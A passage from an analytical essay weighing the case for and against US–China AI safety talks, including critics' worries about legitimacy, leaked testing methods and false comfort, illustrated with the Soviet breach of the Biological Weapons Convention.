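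The evidence is weakest for third-party hosts. Meeting in a neutral city spares both sides the embarrassment of travelling to a rival's capital during a dispute, and it might have saved Blinken's meeting in 2023, but it can't give them a reason to talk. A promise to continue alerts even if everything else stops would be more useful, and the 2024 missile notice suggests that China might keep it.

### The case against talking

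Some critics think that talks do harm even if they run smoothly. They argue that a standing dialogue legitimises a rival by treating China as a responsible co-manager of AI while, according to the United States, Chinese companies are copying American models. In their view, it also gives officials in Washington a reason to delay sanctions or arms sales for fear of spoiling the next meeting. Another concern is that experts may reveal too much, especially about how they test models.

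The most serious objection to the talks is that they create false comfort. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. The convention had no inspections, and many people in the West believed it had dealt with the problem. The US–China incident channel could have a similar effect if the public believed it protected them. Neither government agreed in September to slow anything down (SCSP 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*).

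Former officials reply that Washington knows too little about Chinese AI to refuse talks. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said talks give the United States "visibility into where China is going" and into its successes and failures. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Thorbecke quotes, says leaders who can't see what the other side is doing about safety will "assume the worst" and race harder.

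The reply is convincing on information, as long as the experts have clear instructions about what not to share. But Chu also said that talks could help Washington understand China's vulnerabilities and perhaps exploit them. A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to say less at the next session, and could make the same argument in Beijing for attending. If both sides treat the talks mainly as a chance to spy, neither will learn much about safety.

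The worry that talks give China legitimacy is weaker, because China already has powerful models and a large role in AI governance whether or not Americans meet its officials. Talks would become harmful if Washington started making concessions to get each meeting, such as withholding arms from Taiwan. The risk that talks create false comfort is harder to rule out. They would do damage if either government cited them as a reason to delay testing its own companies' models or protecting its own hospitals and power grid.
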